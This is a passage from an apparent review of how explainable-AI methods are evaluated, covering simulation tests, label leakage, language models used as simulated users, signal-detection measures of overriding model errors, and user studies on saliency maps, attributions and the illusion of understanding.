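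They present NSG as a measure of faithfulness, on the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model on related inputs. The principle is reasonable, but an inaccurate explanation can also help with prediction. If a model relies on cholesterol and its explanation mentions only age, the explanation will still help whenever older patients in the test also have higher cholesterol. An accurate explanation that nobody can follow, meanwhile, will have an NSG of zero. It seems safer to treat NSG as a measure of how much an explanation helps a particular reader predict the model on particular inputs.

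### Controls for a simulation test

Hase and Bansal's study was, by their account, the first to combine the main controls that a simulation test needs. The most basic control is a condition in which users see the same examples of the model's behaviour but no explanations. Without it, researchers cannot tell how much users learned from the explanations and how much from the examples.

In Hase and Bansal's forward test, participants studied 16 examples without explanations and predicted the model's outputs on a set of test items. They then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted the same outputs again. Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement to the explanations alone, which is a little too strong because participants were also seeing the examples and taking the test for the second time. A group that did both rounds without explanations would show how much of the improvement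 comes from practice.

Including a group that sees meaningless explanations also helps, because otherwise researchers might credit an explanation's content with an effect that any highlighting would have had. Random highlights helped people judge the hotel reviews in Guo and colleagues' data. In a small study by Pruthi and colleagues, the crowdworkers who saw random highlights had the highest average, although the differences between the groups were not statistically significant.

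Another control keeps users from scoring well just because they know the right answers. Hase and Bansal chose test items so that the model was right on half and wrong on the other half, with both possible outputs equally common in each half. A user who always gives the true answer then scores 50 percent, the same as someone who guesses. Hase and Bansal told participants about this balance and checked that they understood it.

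However, balancing makes the score less realistic. A user who predicts 90 percent of the model's correct outputs and 40 percent of its errors scores 65 percent on a balanced test. If the model is right 93.5 percent of the time in practice, she will predict about 87 percent of its outputs. The balanced score is better for detecting knowledge of the model, while the realistic score is better for estimating how often the model's behaviour will surprise her.

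The test items should also be identical in every condition, since some are much easier than others. Finally, users should have to make a prediction for every item. Some explanations, such as rules, apply to only a few inputs, and if users could skip the rest, a narrow explanation might appear to work better than a broad one.

### Explanations that give away the answer

Even with these controls, a user can succeed because the explanation contains the answer, a problem called label leakage. For example, LIME's output includes an estimate of the model's predicted probability, so a user who sees it next to a test item can read off the answer. Written explanations often leak the answer too. In one of Hase and colleagues' examples, a model had to say what marathon runners who push themselves too hard might be prone to. The explanation, "if you are running too hard, you are likely to be exhausted",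 points directly to the option "exhaustion".

Good explanations often reveal the answer, so Hase and colleagues don't regard this leakage as a fault in itself. They estimate that about 85 percent of human-written explanations in one dataset and about 97 percent in another reveal the answer. They proposed leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS) to measure whether an explanation also gives the reader information beyond the answer.

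To calculate it, they use a language model as the simulator. It predicts each output three times: from the input alone, from the explanation alone, and from both together. If it predicts correctly from the explanation alone, the explanation counts as leaking. Hase and colleagues then work out the simulatability gain separately for the leaking and the non-leaking explanations, and take the plain average:

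LAS = ½ × (gain for leaking explanations + gain for non-leaking explanations)

Suppose that 90 of 100 explanations leak and raise accuracy from 80 to 100 percent, while the other 10 lower it from 50 to 40 percent. The ordinary gain is 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 10 = 17 points. LAS is only ½ × (20 − 10) = 5 points, because it gives the two groups equal weight.

The adjustment can reverse a ranking. On a set of commonsense questions, the simulator was right 92.3 percent of the time with one model's explanations and 90.1 percent with explanations written by people. But the model's explanations had a LAS of −1.3 points, while the human ones had 14.7.

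How well LAS works depends on how well the simulator detects leaks. Three members of the team did the simulator's task for 600 cases, and their judgments about leakage agreed fairly well with the simulator's (a correlation of 0.53). But they could work out the answer from 87 of the 214 explanations that the simulator classed as non-leaking. Agreement on whether an explanation had helped in a particular case was weaker (a correlation of 0.29).

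Pruthi and colleagues object that LAS fails when nearly every explanation leaks. If all of them leak, the non-leaking group is empty and LAS is undefined. If all but one leak, that one explanation determines half of the score. For example, on yes-or-no questions where guessing gives 50 percent accuracy and the leaking explanations raise it to 100, LAS is 75 points if the non-leaking explanation turns a wrong prediction into a right one, and 25 points if it changes nothing.

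Pruthi and colleagues' solution is to withhold explanations during the test. They train a student model to predict a teacher model from examples of the teacher's outputs, with or without explanations, and then test its predictions on new inputs. They compare this to learning how an admissions committee decides. A rejection letter that gives "too many applications" as the only reason reveals the decision about one applicant but doesn't help anyone predict the next.

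One experiment checked whether explanations could still raise scores by revealing the teacher's answer. It used a trivial explanation that highlighted the first tenth of a review if the teacher had classified it as positive and the next tenth if negative. A reader who knew this code could get a perfect score in a test that showed the highlights. A student trained on 1,000 reviews with these highlights, but tested without them, predicted 82.8 percent of the teacher's outputs, compared with 91.5 percent for a student trained without explanations. A student trained with explanations from the best attribution method predicted 93.9 percent.

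The result for a weaker type of student, trained on 4,000 reviews, fits less well. It scored 71.1 percent without explanations, 77.4 percent with the trivial ones and 75.8 percent with random ones. Practising on any highlights, even random ones, may have helped it learn, which is another reason to include a condition with random explanations.

The gain in such a test depends on how many examples the student has seen. With human-written highlights, it was 6 points after 600 reviews but 2.9 after 1,200, since a student with more examples can learn more without explanations. A student could also get a perfect score if the "explanation" were a complete list of the teacher's weights. Pruthi and colleagues rule this out by allowing only explanations that people can read and by using students built differently from the teacher.

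Sun and colleagues later went back to showing the explanations during the test. They acknowledge that written explanations can leak the output, but they consider attributions safe because they contain only what is already in the input. Pruthi and colleagues' trivial highlights are a counterexample, because every highlighted word comes from the input but the position of the highlights reveals the output. A gain measured with Sun and colleagues' method may therefore be partly due to leakage.

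Removing the explanation is the right way to measure what a user has learned about the model in general, but it can't detect help that the user gets only while looking at the explanation. For example, an officer who reads a new chart with every application might benefit from each chart without remembering any of them.

### Language models in place of users

Tests with people are slow and expensive. Hase and Bansal needed 32 trained students to collect about 2,100 responses. In *ConSim*, Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) used language models as simulators instead of people, and running one of these models on 24,560 experimental settings cost about seven dollars. They see this as a way to choose which explanations to test with people, not as a replacement for those tests.

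ConSim was designed for concept-based explanations. These are made by finding patterns in a network's activations, describing each pattern with words that activate it strongly, and scoring how much it contributed to an output. The test has three phases:

- In the initial phase, the simulator reads a description of the task and, in some conditions, a general explanation of which concepts matter for each class.
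- In the learning phase, it sees 20 texts with the model's outputs, with or without an explanation of each output.
- In the evaluation phase, it predicts the model's outputs for 20 new texts, without any explanations for them.

The model is right on about half of the 40 texts and wrong on the rest. The score is ordinary simulation accuracy. Because scores from different datasets or models aren't comparable, the protocol compares two explanation methods only when everything else is the same. It then ranks each method by how many of the others it matches or beats at least half the time.

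The protocol includes nearly all of the controls described above, but in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) found two ways for a simulator to score well without learning how the model works. They repeated the experiments on six datasets, added attributions and written reasons, and used four language models as simulators. The concept methods ranked in broadly the same order as before, but the differences between them were small when the simulator could see the class names.

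One condition gave the simulator only the task description and the class names, without explanations or examples of the model's behaviour. It still scored above 0.7 on several datasets. The model misclassified half of the texts, so a simulator that always gave the true answers would score only 0.5. To reach 0.7, a simulator must reproduce at least 40 percent of the model's errors, even if it predicts all of the correct outputs. Perhaps the same texts are difficult for both the simulator and the model. Balancing right and wrong outputs therefore doesn't prevent a simulator from scoring well without explanations if it tends to make the same mistakes as the model.

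Adding explanations made little difference. With three of the four simulators, concept-based explanations generally raised the score by one to three points, attributions helped less, and written reasons did not reliably help. The fourth simulator, Llama-3.1-8B, mostly did worse with explanations. On average, a simulator gave the same answers for 77 to 90 percent of the texts in any two conditions, including the one with no explanations or examples.

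Poché and colleagues suggest that the simulators mostly solve the classification task themselves and make little use of anything else. The clearest sign is that, without examples, every simulator gave the true label for more than 90 percent of a set of movie reviews, but overall they matched the model's output only about half the time.

The content of the explanations also hardly seemed to matter. In one task, a model had to tell from short biographies whether someone was a dentist, a physician or a surgeon. One method described the main concept for "dentist" with words such as "Dentistry" and "teeth". Another gave "Scholarship", "Professor" and "Faculty" as evidence against "dentist". The average score was 0.712 with both methods. Explanations helped most when the task itself was difficult, such as distinguishing anger from annoyance. Explicitly telling the simulators to imitate another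 classifier generally lowered their scores.

As Poché and colleagues say, this doesn't prove that the simulators ignored the explanations. The explanations may have contained little that the simulators didn't already know, and either could result in a small gain.

To stop simulators from solving the task themselves, ConSim in some conditions replaced the class names with labels such as "Class_0", so that the simulator had to learn what each label stood for from the examples and explanations. To test this defence, Poché and colleagues invented an explanation that only names the class. For example, it might explain the output "surgeon" with the concept "surgeon", which does not show how the model recognises surgeons.

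This explanation scored only 0.002 above no explanation when the class names were visible, but 0.022 to 0.138 above every other method when they were hidden. It revealed that "Class_0" meant "surgeon", so the simulator could classify the new texts by itself. Leakage therefore affected the result even though the simulator saw no explanations during the evaluation phase. Replacing the class names in the explanations as well would not fully solve the problem, because a synonym could reveal the same thing.

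Poché and colleagues make five recommendations:

- Include more of the model's errors than would occur naturally, so that the test depends on how this particular model behaves.
- Include an explanation that only leaks the label, and check that the methods under test can beat it.
- Use several language models as simulators, prefer the more capable ones, and report the results for each.
- Repeat the test with enough different samples to get stable estimates, and report the size of each effect as well as its statistical significance.
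- Choose new or difficult tasks that a simulator can't solve from what it already knows.

Their simulators had at most 15 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and did not reason step by step before answering, so larger models might make better use of explanations. At least three of the five simulators that Mayne and colleagues used were larger. But a more capable simulator is also better at the task itself, so explanations may make a difference only on harder tasks.

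### Measures of correction

Simulation tests don't measure whether a user can correct a model. She gets the same credit for predicting an error as for predicting a correct output, and she never has to say which is which. To measure overriding, researchers can let her see the model's output, ask for her own decision, and calculate two accuracies:

accuracy on the model's errors = errors she replaces with the right answer ÷ all of the model's errors

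accuracy on the model's correct outputs = correct outputs she keeps ÷ all of the model's correct outputs

A user's overall accuracy can hide a failure to correct the model's errors or to accept its correct outputs. If a model is right 80 percent of the time, a loan officer who accepts every recommendation is also right 80 percent of the time but never catches an error. Measuring accuracy only on the model's errors can also mislead. An officer who rejects every recommendation to approve or refuse a loan corrects all of the model's errors but also reverses all of its correct recommendations.

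An explanation that makes a user more suspicious of everything will therefore improve her accuracy on errors, even if it doesn't help her recognise them. Signal detection theory, which researchers developed for tasks such as spotting aircraft on a radar screen, separates these two effects. In the loan case, the hit rate H is the share of wrong recommendations that the officer overrides, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of right ones that she overrides. Her sensitivity, d′, is how well she tells them apart, and her criterion, c, is how reluctant she is to override anything:

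d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

The function z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.2) is about −0.84. A d′ of zero means she overrides right and wrong recommendations equally often. A lower c means she overrides more readily.

Suppose a model makes 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. The table compares an officer's decisions with no explanation, with explanation A, and with explanation B.

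| Condition | Wrong outputs overridden | Right outputs overridden | Correct decisions | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 10 of 20 (50%) | 16 of 80 (20%) | 74 | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| Explanation A | 14 of 20 (70%) | 30 of 80 (37.5%) | 64 | 0.84 | −0.10 |
| Explanation B | 14 of 20 (70%) | 7 of 80 (8.75%) | 87 | 1.88 | 0.42 |

Both explanations raise her accuracy on the model's errors from 50 to 70 percent. With A, her sensitivity stays the same and her criterion falls, so she only becomes more distrustful. She makes ten more mistakes than without an explanation, and 16 more than if she had accepted every recommendation. With B, she is as reluctant to override as before but much better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones.

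The calculation assumes that her levels of suspicion for right and wrong outputs follow two bell curves of the same width, which may not be true. It also needs enough errors. With only 20, each extra error she catches raises the hit rate by 5 points, and if she catches all of them, z has no finite value. Adding errors would make the estimate steadier, but officers who find that half of the recommendations are wrong may become more suspicious than they would be at work, which would change the criterion.

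A rise in d′ doesn't show that the officer understands the model better, either. She may have noticed an error because she knows about loans, or because an applicant told her something that wasn't on the form. Researchers therefore need a comparison condition here too, with the same cases and background information but no explanation.

The best criterion depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If a bad loan loses the bank far more than a good one earns, officers should override approvals readily, even though they will turn away some people who would have repaid. Researchers should then calculate hit and false-alarm rates separately for approvals and refusals, because an officer may be right to distrust one and not the other.

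## Whether explanations help people predict a model

Explanations have helped people predict a model in some controlled experiments and have made no measurable difference in many others. A method that works on one dataset can fail on another. Even when an explanation is entirely correct, some people predict no better than chance. How well people think they understand a model is also a poor guide to how well they can predict it.

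### Gains that depend on the data and the task

In their 2020 study, Hase and Bansal compared five kinds of explanation:

- LIME scores
- rules from a method called Anchor
- prototypes
- "decision boundary" explanations, which change an input step by step until the output flips
- a composite of the other four

The models classified movie review excerpts as positive or negative, or predicted from a person's record whether they earned more than $50,000 a year. Before seeing explanations, the students correctly predicted 62.7 percent of the outputs for reviews and 70.7 percent for income records. The table shows the change in their accuracy, in percentage points, once they had explanations. Each dataset column combines the forward and counterfactual tests, and each test column combines the two datasets.

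| Explanation | Movie reviews | Income records | Forward tests | Counterfactual tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only two of these changes differ clearly from zero. LIME helped with income records (95 percent confidence interval 2.4 to 20.1), and prototypes helped in counterfactual tests (1.0 to 18.1). Both gains are tentative, because about one of the 20 comparisons would pass the usual 5 percent threshold by chance even if no explanation worked.

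The composite contained the most information, and the students gave it some of the highest ratings, but it raised accuracy on income records by only 0.3 points. The interval extends about 10 points either way, so the true gain may be larger. Still, there is no sign that the benefits of the four explanations added up.

Individual test items give some idea of when an explanation helps. One item replaced "sucks" with "bothers" in the sentence "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two". LIME had scored "funny" and "moment" as positive and "sucks" as the only notable negative word. Since the positive words remained, a user could work out that the output would stay positive. Among students with LIME or prototype explanations, correct answers to this item rose from three out of six to five out of six.

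Another item replaced the word "bittersweet" with "teary" and changed two other words. Anchor's rule for the original output was that reviews containing "bittersweet" are very likely to be classified as positive. The rule did not apply to the altered review, so it gave no information about what the model would do. Across all methods, only 7 of 13 answers to this item were correct. Researchers still use this kind of test, and *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) applies it to language models.

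Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, found similarly uneven results with saliency maps. They tested six methods on three pairs of image classes, with about 240 people for each pair. Of the eight groups of participants, six each saw maps from a different method, one saw no maps, and one saw maps that marked the most eye-catching parts of each picture, independently of the model.

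Participants studied five images with the model's outputs, predicted the outputs for seven new images without any maps, and then repeated both steps twice with other images. Each participant took the test under only one condition, so practice could not inflate the gains as it could in Hase and Bansal's study. Participants could also look back at the images they had studied, so the test depended less on memory.

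The maps helped most with a model that told huskies from wolves by the background. In the last round, people without maps correctly predicted 62.9 percent of its outputs, while people who had studied maps from the best method, Grad-CAM, correctly predicted 84.1 percent. The irrelevant maps did not help (61.4 percent), so the gain did not come merely from looking at the pictures more closely.

The best methods raised people's accuracy in predicting the model by about an eighth over the three rounds when the images showed leaves from two plant families that laypeople cannot easily tell apart. Grad-CAM raised it by about a third for huskies and wolves. No method helped with two species of fox. In the last round of the fox task, people without maps predicted 58.8 percent of the outputs correctly, and the six groups with maps averaged between 54.1 and 62.6 percent.

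Colin and colleagues suggest that a saliency map shows which part of an image a model relies on, but not which feature of that part it uses. If a map highlights the snow behind a wolf, users can easily tell that the model is responding to snow. If it highlights a fox's ear, they still don't know whether the model is responding to the ear's shape, its width or something else. In support, Colin and colleagues found that the maps helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes were more alike by an automated measure. But the comparison covers only three pairs of classes, so some other difference between the foxes and the rest could explain the result.

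The best format for an explanation also depends on the data when the inputs are facts in a table. In *Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026), 340 people worked with a list of weights, a decision tree or a mixture of both, over 27,600 trials. The weights helped most with a model of wine quality, where the effects of the inputs roughly add up, while the tree helped most with a model that classified mushrooms, where they do not.

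### Changing an output without being able to predict it

Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021), in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, thought prediction might be too hard a test for people who have seen only a few examples. Someone may learn that certain words make a model more likely to give one answer without learning how all the words in a text combine to affect the answer. The researchers therefore also asked participants to change the model's output.

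The task was to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. People get this right only about 60 percent of the time, so participants could not do well by judging the reviews themselves. The two models were both right nearly 90 percent of the time. One was a linear model, which gives each word a weight and adds up the weights. The other was BERT, a neural network for text.

For each of 20 training reviews, a participant first guessed the model's output. She then had three minutes to edit the review, without changing what it said about the stay, so that the model became less confident or, if possible, switched to the other answer. The output, confidence and highlighted words updated as she typed, so participants saw the model's response to about 225 texts on average. After every two training reviews, she completed a test review, which worked the same way but had no highlights.

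Some groups working with BERT saw highlights from LIME or from integrated gradients, another attribution method. For other groups, the explanation was the word weights of a linear model that Arora and colleagues had trained to imitate BERT. The linear model gave the same output as BERT on 88.2 percent of about 13,700 other hotel reviews. One group also saw a list of the 40 words that most influenced the linear model, 20 for each answer. The table gives the results for all 173 participants, in percent.

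| Model | Explanation | Outputs predicted | Outputs flipped in training | Outputs flipped in test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | None | 53.1 | 8.2 | 15.0 |
| Linear | Word weights | 54.5 | 36.7 | 16.0 |
| BERT | None | 57.1 | 15.0 | 12.4 |
| BERT | LIME | 56.4 | 14.4 | 7.7 |
| BERT | Integrated gradients | 56.6 | 23.6 | 13.6 |
| BERT | Word weights from the copy | 60.5 | 32.2 | 21.3 |
| BERT | The same weights and the word list | 55.7 | 40.6 | 31.6 |

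No explanation reliably improved prediction, even for the linear model. The figures may slightly understate any benefit, because they include guesses from early in the session, when participants had seen few explanations.

The results for editing were different. Participants who saw the linear model's weights while editing flipped more than four times as many outputs as those who didn't, but most of this advantage disappeared when the highlights were removed. In the test, the participants who had seen the weights lowered the model's confidence by 8.9 points, compared with 5.9 points for those without explanations. Arora and colleagues call this difference significant, but its 95 percent interval runs from −0.2 to 6.0 points, so the true difference may be zero.

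The word list had a more lasting effect. People who had seen it flipped 31.6 percent of BERT's outputs in the test, compared with 12.4 percent for people who saw no explanations, and about one in five of their edits used a word from the list. The list contains words that matter across many reviews, whereas a word highlighted in one review may never come up again.

The same people predicted BERT's outputs no better than anyone else. Knowing a few influential words can be enough to change an output, but predicting one requires weighing those words against everything else in the review. Similarly, a loan officer who knows that credit history counts heavily can tell a refused applicant what would help, even if she can't predict decisions about applicants with both strengths and weaknesses.

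Bin Rawshan and colleagues found that changing an output was harder than predicting it, but their participants had only one attempt, could alter only one input and got no feedback. Arora and colleagues' participants could keep trying until the model responded to their edits. Flipping an output didn't correct the model, however. The edits didn't make a fake review genuine, so flipping a correct output made it wrong.

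### How correct an explanation has to be

An explanation might fail to help because it misrepresents the model. Colin and colleagues checked this by removing the pixels that a map ranked highest and measuring how far the model's score fell. Maps that did well on this measure of correctness were no more useful to participants, and some were among the least useful. But the six methods' maps also differ in other ways, such as how cluttered they look, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of correctness.

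Baer and colleagues isolated the effect of an explanation's correctness in 2026 by controlling correctness directly. They generated curves and assigned each one to a class by their own rule instead of using a real classifier, so they knew exactly what a correct explanation would show.

Each curve had 200 points and consisted mostly of random ups and downs. Baer and colleagues added a peak to curves in class A and a valley to curves in class B. The added peak or valley was 30 points wide and could be anywhere on the curve. Participants could not easily pick it out because the random part had peaks and valleys of similar size. A coloured overlay, made to look like a feature attribution, showed them where it was.

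The overlay marked only the location of the feature, not whether it was a peak or a valley, so it did not reveal the class. To predict the output, a participant had to look at the curve under the highlight and know which shape went with which class.

Baer and colleagues made explanations less correct by shifting the highlight sideways so that it covered only 85, 70 or 55 percent of the feature. They kept the colours and the amount of blur the same. Each participant saw one level of correctness throughout. Participants first predicted the class of 20 curves and learned the right answer after each, then predicted 20 more without feedback but still with highlights. Random guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

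| Correctness | Participants | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation | Participants who named the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 23.7 points | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17.9 points | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 13.1 points | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 12.5 points | 2 |

Accuracy was 14.6 points lower at 70 percent correctness than at 100 percent (interval 7.0 to 22.2). Between 70 and 55 percent it fell by 1.9 points, and the data rule out a fall of 10 points or more. Between 100 and 85 percent the estimated fall was 6.6 points, but the interval runs from a fall of 14.8 points to a rise of 1.7, so it is unclear from this study whether small inaccuracies matter.

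Baer and colleagues interpret these results as evidence of a threshold. On this view, explanations become less useful as their correctness falls, until they stop helping at some point between 100 and 70 percent, after which further errors make no difference. If so, improving a method from 55 to 70 percent correctness would not make its explanations more useful.

However, the averages alone don't establish a threshold, because a steady decline that stopped at chance would look much the same. The estimated losses from 100 to 85 percent correctness and from 85 to 70 percent were similar, at 6.6 and 8.1 points. At 70 percent, participants were already only 4.4 points above chance, so their accuracy had little room to fall further.

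With fully correct highlights, some participants did very well and others stayed near 50 percent. At 70 and 55 percent correctness, nobody scored above 75 percent. If everyone in a group guessed on 20 items, their scores would have a standard deviation of about 11 points, which is close to the 12.5 points in the 55 percent group. Less correct highlights therefore reduced the number of people who found a way to use them at all, rather than making everyone slightly worse.

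The reason for this effect is less clear. At 70 percent correctness, the highlight still covered 21 of the 30 points that mattered, so someone who already knew the rule might have done quite well. But participants had to discover the rule, and a shifted highlight also drew their attention to part of the curve that was irrelevant to the class. Baer and colleagues say they can't tell from their data whether participants lacked usable information or were distracted from it.

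Every group saw highlights, so the study also didn't measure how much the explanations helped compared with having none. Because the simulated classifier was always right, a correct explanation of the classifier also correctly explained the task. A real model may rely on a spurious pattern, in which case an accurate explanation may look wrong to a user who knows the subject.

### Predicting well with the wrong rule

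Few of the people who saw fully correct highlights scored near the 69 percent average. Of these 51 participants, 23 predicted at least 16 of the 20 outputs correctly. Someone who guessed would do that well only about once in 170 attempts, so these 23 had almost certainly learned something.

This result can have the same average as one in which everyone learned a little. If 45 percent of a group scored 90 and the rest scored 52, the mean would be about 69, the same as if everyone scored 69. A clearer explanation might help the whole group if everyone has learned a little, but if half the group has learned nothing, researchers first need to find out where those people got stuck. Studies should therefore report how many participants reach a useful level of accuracy as well as the mean.

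After the test, participants described the pattern they thought the AI used. Of the 23 high scorers, 12 correctly mentioned local peaks and valleys, 9 named something else, and 2 named no pattern. By contrast, only 2 of the 14 people who named the right pattern were not high scorers.

At 85 percent correctness, naming the rule was a weaker sign that someone could predict the model. Of the 17 people who named it, only 8 correctly predicted at least 16 outputs. Some may have known the rule but looked in the wrong place because the highlight was shifted. Others may have got credit for briefly mentioning "peaks" without understanding much more.

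A participant could predict well and still describe the wrong pattern for several reasons. She may recognise the right shape without being able to put it into words, or she may have learned a shortcut that usually gives the same answer, such as checking whether the curve first rises or falls under the highlight. Some of the mismatch may also come from the scoring, since the two people who classified the descriptions initially disagreed on 27 of 200.

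A high score on this test therefore shows that someone can predict similar cases while looking at the explanation. That may be all a loan officer needs if a chart accompanies every application. But the score does not show that she knows what the model responds to, or that she could predict it without the chart. The participants with the wrong rule would presumably do worse on curves where their rule and the right one gave different answers. A researcher who wants to know which rule people are using should include such curves, for example one with a valley in the middle of a long rise.

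Asking people to state the rule would classify 11 of the 23 high scorers as having understood nothing, so it is not a better test by itself. A low prediction score is also ambiguous. Six of the participants with fully correct highlights described only the overlay, not the curve. They may not have realised that the colours were meant to point them to part of the curve, in which case their problem was with the format of the explanation rather than with the classifier's rule.

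### The feeling of understanding

The psychologists Rozenblit and Keil named the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. They asked laypeople to rate how well they understood devices and natural phenomena, then had them write explanations or answer questions about them. The ratings fell afterwards, which suggests that people had overestimated their understanding. The effect was stronger for how things work than for facts, procedures or the plots of films.

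Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, summarise four reasons that psychologists give for the illusion:

- People overestimate how well they will remember what they have seen.
- If they can name the main parts of a system, they assume they know how the parts work.
- They don't know what a complete explanation would include, so they can't tell how far they are from one.
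- They rarely practise explaining complicated things.

The point about naming parts applies directly to feature attributions, which name the inputs that mattered but don't show how they interact.

Chromik and colleagues tested whether attributions produce this illusion. Their model used seven facts about a borrower to estimate the risk of default. Participants saw a table of 16 loan requests in which the colour of each cell showed how much that fact had raised or lowered the estimate, according to SHAP. They could load more requests and try invented ones. They then wrote how they thought the model worked, answered eight prediction questions and saw their results. After each step, they rated their understanding from 1 to 7. The study had 40 supervised participants and 107 who took part online.

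| Rated after | Supervised | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing outputs only | Not asked | 4.33 |
| Exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| Answering the prediction questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

Explanations made the online participants feel that they understood the model better, but on average they answered only 2.66 of the eight questions correctly, where guessing would give 1.86. The supervised participants did slightly better, with 2.85. Answering the questions did not lower either group's average rating of their own understanding, so people apparently could not tell how badly they were doing until they saw their results. The supervised participants, who spent more than twice as long exploring the explanations, had already lowered their ratings when they tried to write down what they knew.

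Comments from six participants who thought aloud suggest how these false impressions arise. They noticed unusual cases and generalized from them. For example, one concluded that self-employed people in rural areas were high risk and missed that gender also played a part.

Everyone in the study saw the explanations before answering the questions, so the study doesn't show that the explanations failed to improve prediction. Lowering one's rating after a poor result is also reasonable, so the final drop is not itself a bias. The evidence for an illusion is that people rated their understanding above the middle of the scale even though they could predict so little.

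### Reading in what an explanation leaves out

An accurate explanation can also give people false beliefs if they take it to cover more than it does. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested this with 200 people and two models that predicted disease risk. They chose models simple enough to guarantee that every explanation was accurate. Participants saw four kinds of explanation: the model itself, a chart of each input's overall importance, a plot of how the output changed with two of the inputs, and a counterfactual.

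For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation gave enough information to judge only one of them true or false. For example, the importance chart might show that glucose mattered most to the model, but not whether a higher body mass index and more insulin would raise the predicted risk, because the chart did not show whether each feature raised or lowered the prediction.

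When the explanation showed whether the statement was true, 85 percent of answers were correct for the plot, 68 percent for the importance chart, 53 percent for the counterfactual and 50 percent for the model itself. When it did not, counterfactuals had the highest share of correct answers, at 39 percent. So with every kind of explanation, most people claimed to have learned something it did not contain.

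When an explanation didn't settle whether a statement was true, people who wrongly answered "true" or "false" were more confident than those who saw that they couldn't tell, although the difference was statistically significant only for the importance chart and the model itself. On statements that an explanation did settle, people who were right were more confident than people who were wrong.

People may have made some of these errors for reasons other than the explanations. They may be reluctant to choose "cannot infer" in a test because it feels like giving up. They may also have relied on the common knowledge that being overweight raises the risk of diabetes.

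Xuan and colleagues' data only partly support their conclusion that explanations which are easier to understand are also easier to over-interpret. The plot and the importance chart were the easiest to understand, and they led to more over-interpretation than counterfactuals did. But they did not reliably lead to more than showing the model itself, which was among the hardest to understand. The study didn't test prediction, though someone who reads a direction of effect into an importance chart may well predict some outputs wrongly.

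Baer and colleagues' data give some idea of when people's ratings of explanations can be trusted. With fully correct highlights, participants who rated the explanations more highly also tended to predict better, with correlations between 0.28 and 0.43 for the five questions they answered. At lower levels of correctness, the correlations were mostly close to zero, even at 85 percent, where some people still predicted very well.

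Even with fully correct highlights, ratings were related to accuracy mainly among the high scorers, and almost unrelated to it among the others. These groups were small and the analysis was exploratory, but the result resembles what Xuan and colleagues found about confidence. People's confidence seems to reflect their accuracy when the explanation contains the answer and they have found it, but otherwise to be weakly or even inversely related to it. At 55 percent correctness, 37 percent of participants still agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59 percent at full correctness.

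This makes ratings less useful in practice, because a developer usually doesn't know how correct an explanation is and so can't tell whether users' ratings are informative. Ratings are also least informative about the users who most need help.

### Why explanations often make no difference

When a study finds that an explanation did not improve prediction, the explanation may lack the information users need, users may be unable to apply that information, or the test may be too weak to detect an improvement. The likely reason seems to differ between studies, and each reason requires a different response.

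The explanations most likely failed with foxes because they left out information, if Colin and colleagues are right that users needed to know which features the model used and not only where they were in the image. Missing information also explains why Anchor's rule about "bittersweet" didn't help once the word was gone. In the hotel study, the word list helped people change BERT's outputs, but LIME did not. The participants came from the same pool and worked with the same model, so LIME's failure can't be due to a general inability to use explanations.

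Baer and colleagues provide the clearest evidence of people failing to apply information. Fully correct highlights gave 23 people enough information to predict at least 80 percent of the outputs, but 28 others with the same kind of highlights predicted fewer. Bin Rawshan and colleagues found that people predicted less accurately when they had to remember a decision tree than when they could see the same tree. Having to remember weights did not reduce accuracy in this way. Arora and colleagues report that, in the apartment-price experiments, people could predict a linear model with two inputs but not one with eight.

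Weak tests are a particular concern with Hase and Bansal's results, because most of their intervals extend 8 to 12 points on either side of the estimate. They would probably have missed a real gain of 5 points. Colin and colleagues' test detected large effects for huskies and wolves but may have missed a small one for foxes. Scoring predictions only as right or wrong also hides partial progress. Measuring how far participants could lower the model's confidence, as Arora and colleagues did, can show that someone has learned part of what drives an output.

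The linear model in the hotel study is the hardest case to explain. Its weights were entirely accurate, but participants saw weights only for the words in their training reviews, and the test reviews contained others. Even if they had seen every weight, they would have had to add up dozens of numbers in their heads. The interval for the effect on prediction runs from −2.1 to 6.7 points, so a modest gain may also have gone undetected. To separate these possibilities, researchers could let one group look up the weight of every word in a test review and give another group the same weights with a tool that adds them up. If only the group with the tool predicted well, the obstacle would be the arithmetic rather than missing weights.

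## Whether explanations help people correct a model

A user who knows a model's rule exactly can predict every output and still not know which outputs are wrong. For example, a model might price apartments by adding $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot to a fixed amount. A user can calculate its price for a small apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. But to see that the price is too high, she has to know that few buyers would pay $700,000 for a second and third bathroom in a one-bedroom home, and she can't learn that from the model's weights.

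Chen and colleagues' proof covers this case, but most people know enough about apartments to find three bathrooms odd. Seeing the model's weights might still help them by showing where their knowledge applies.

### The apartment-price experiments

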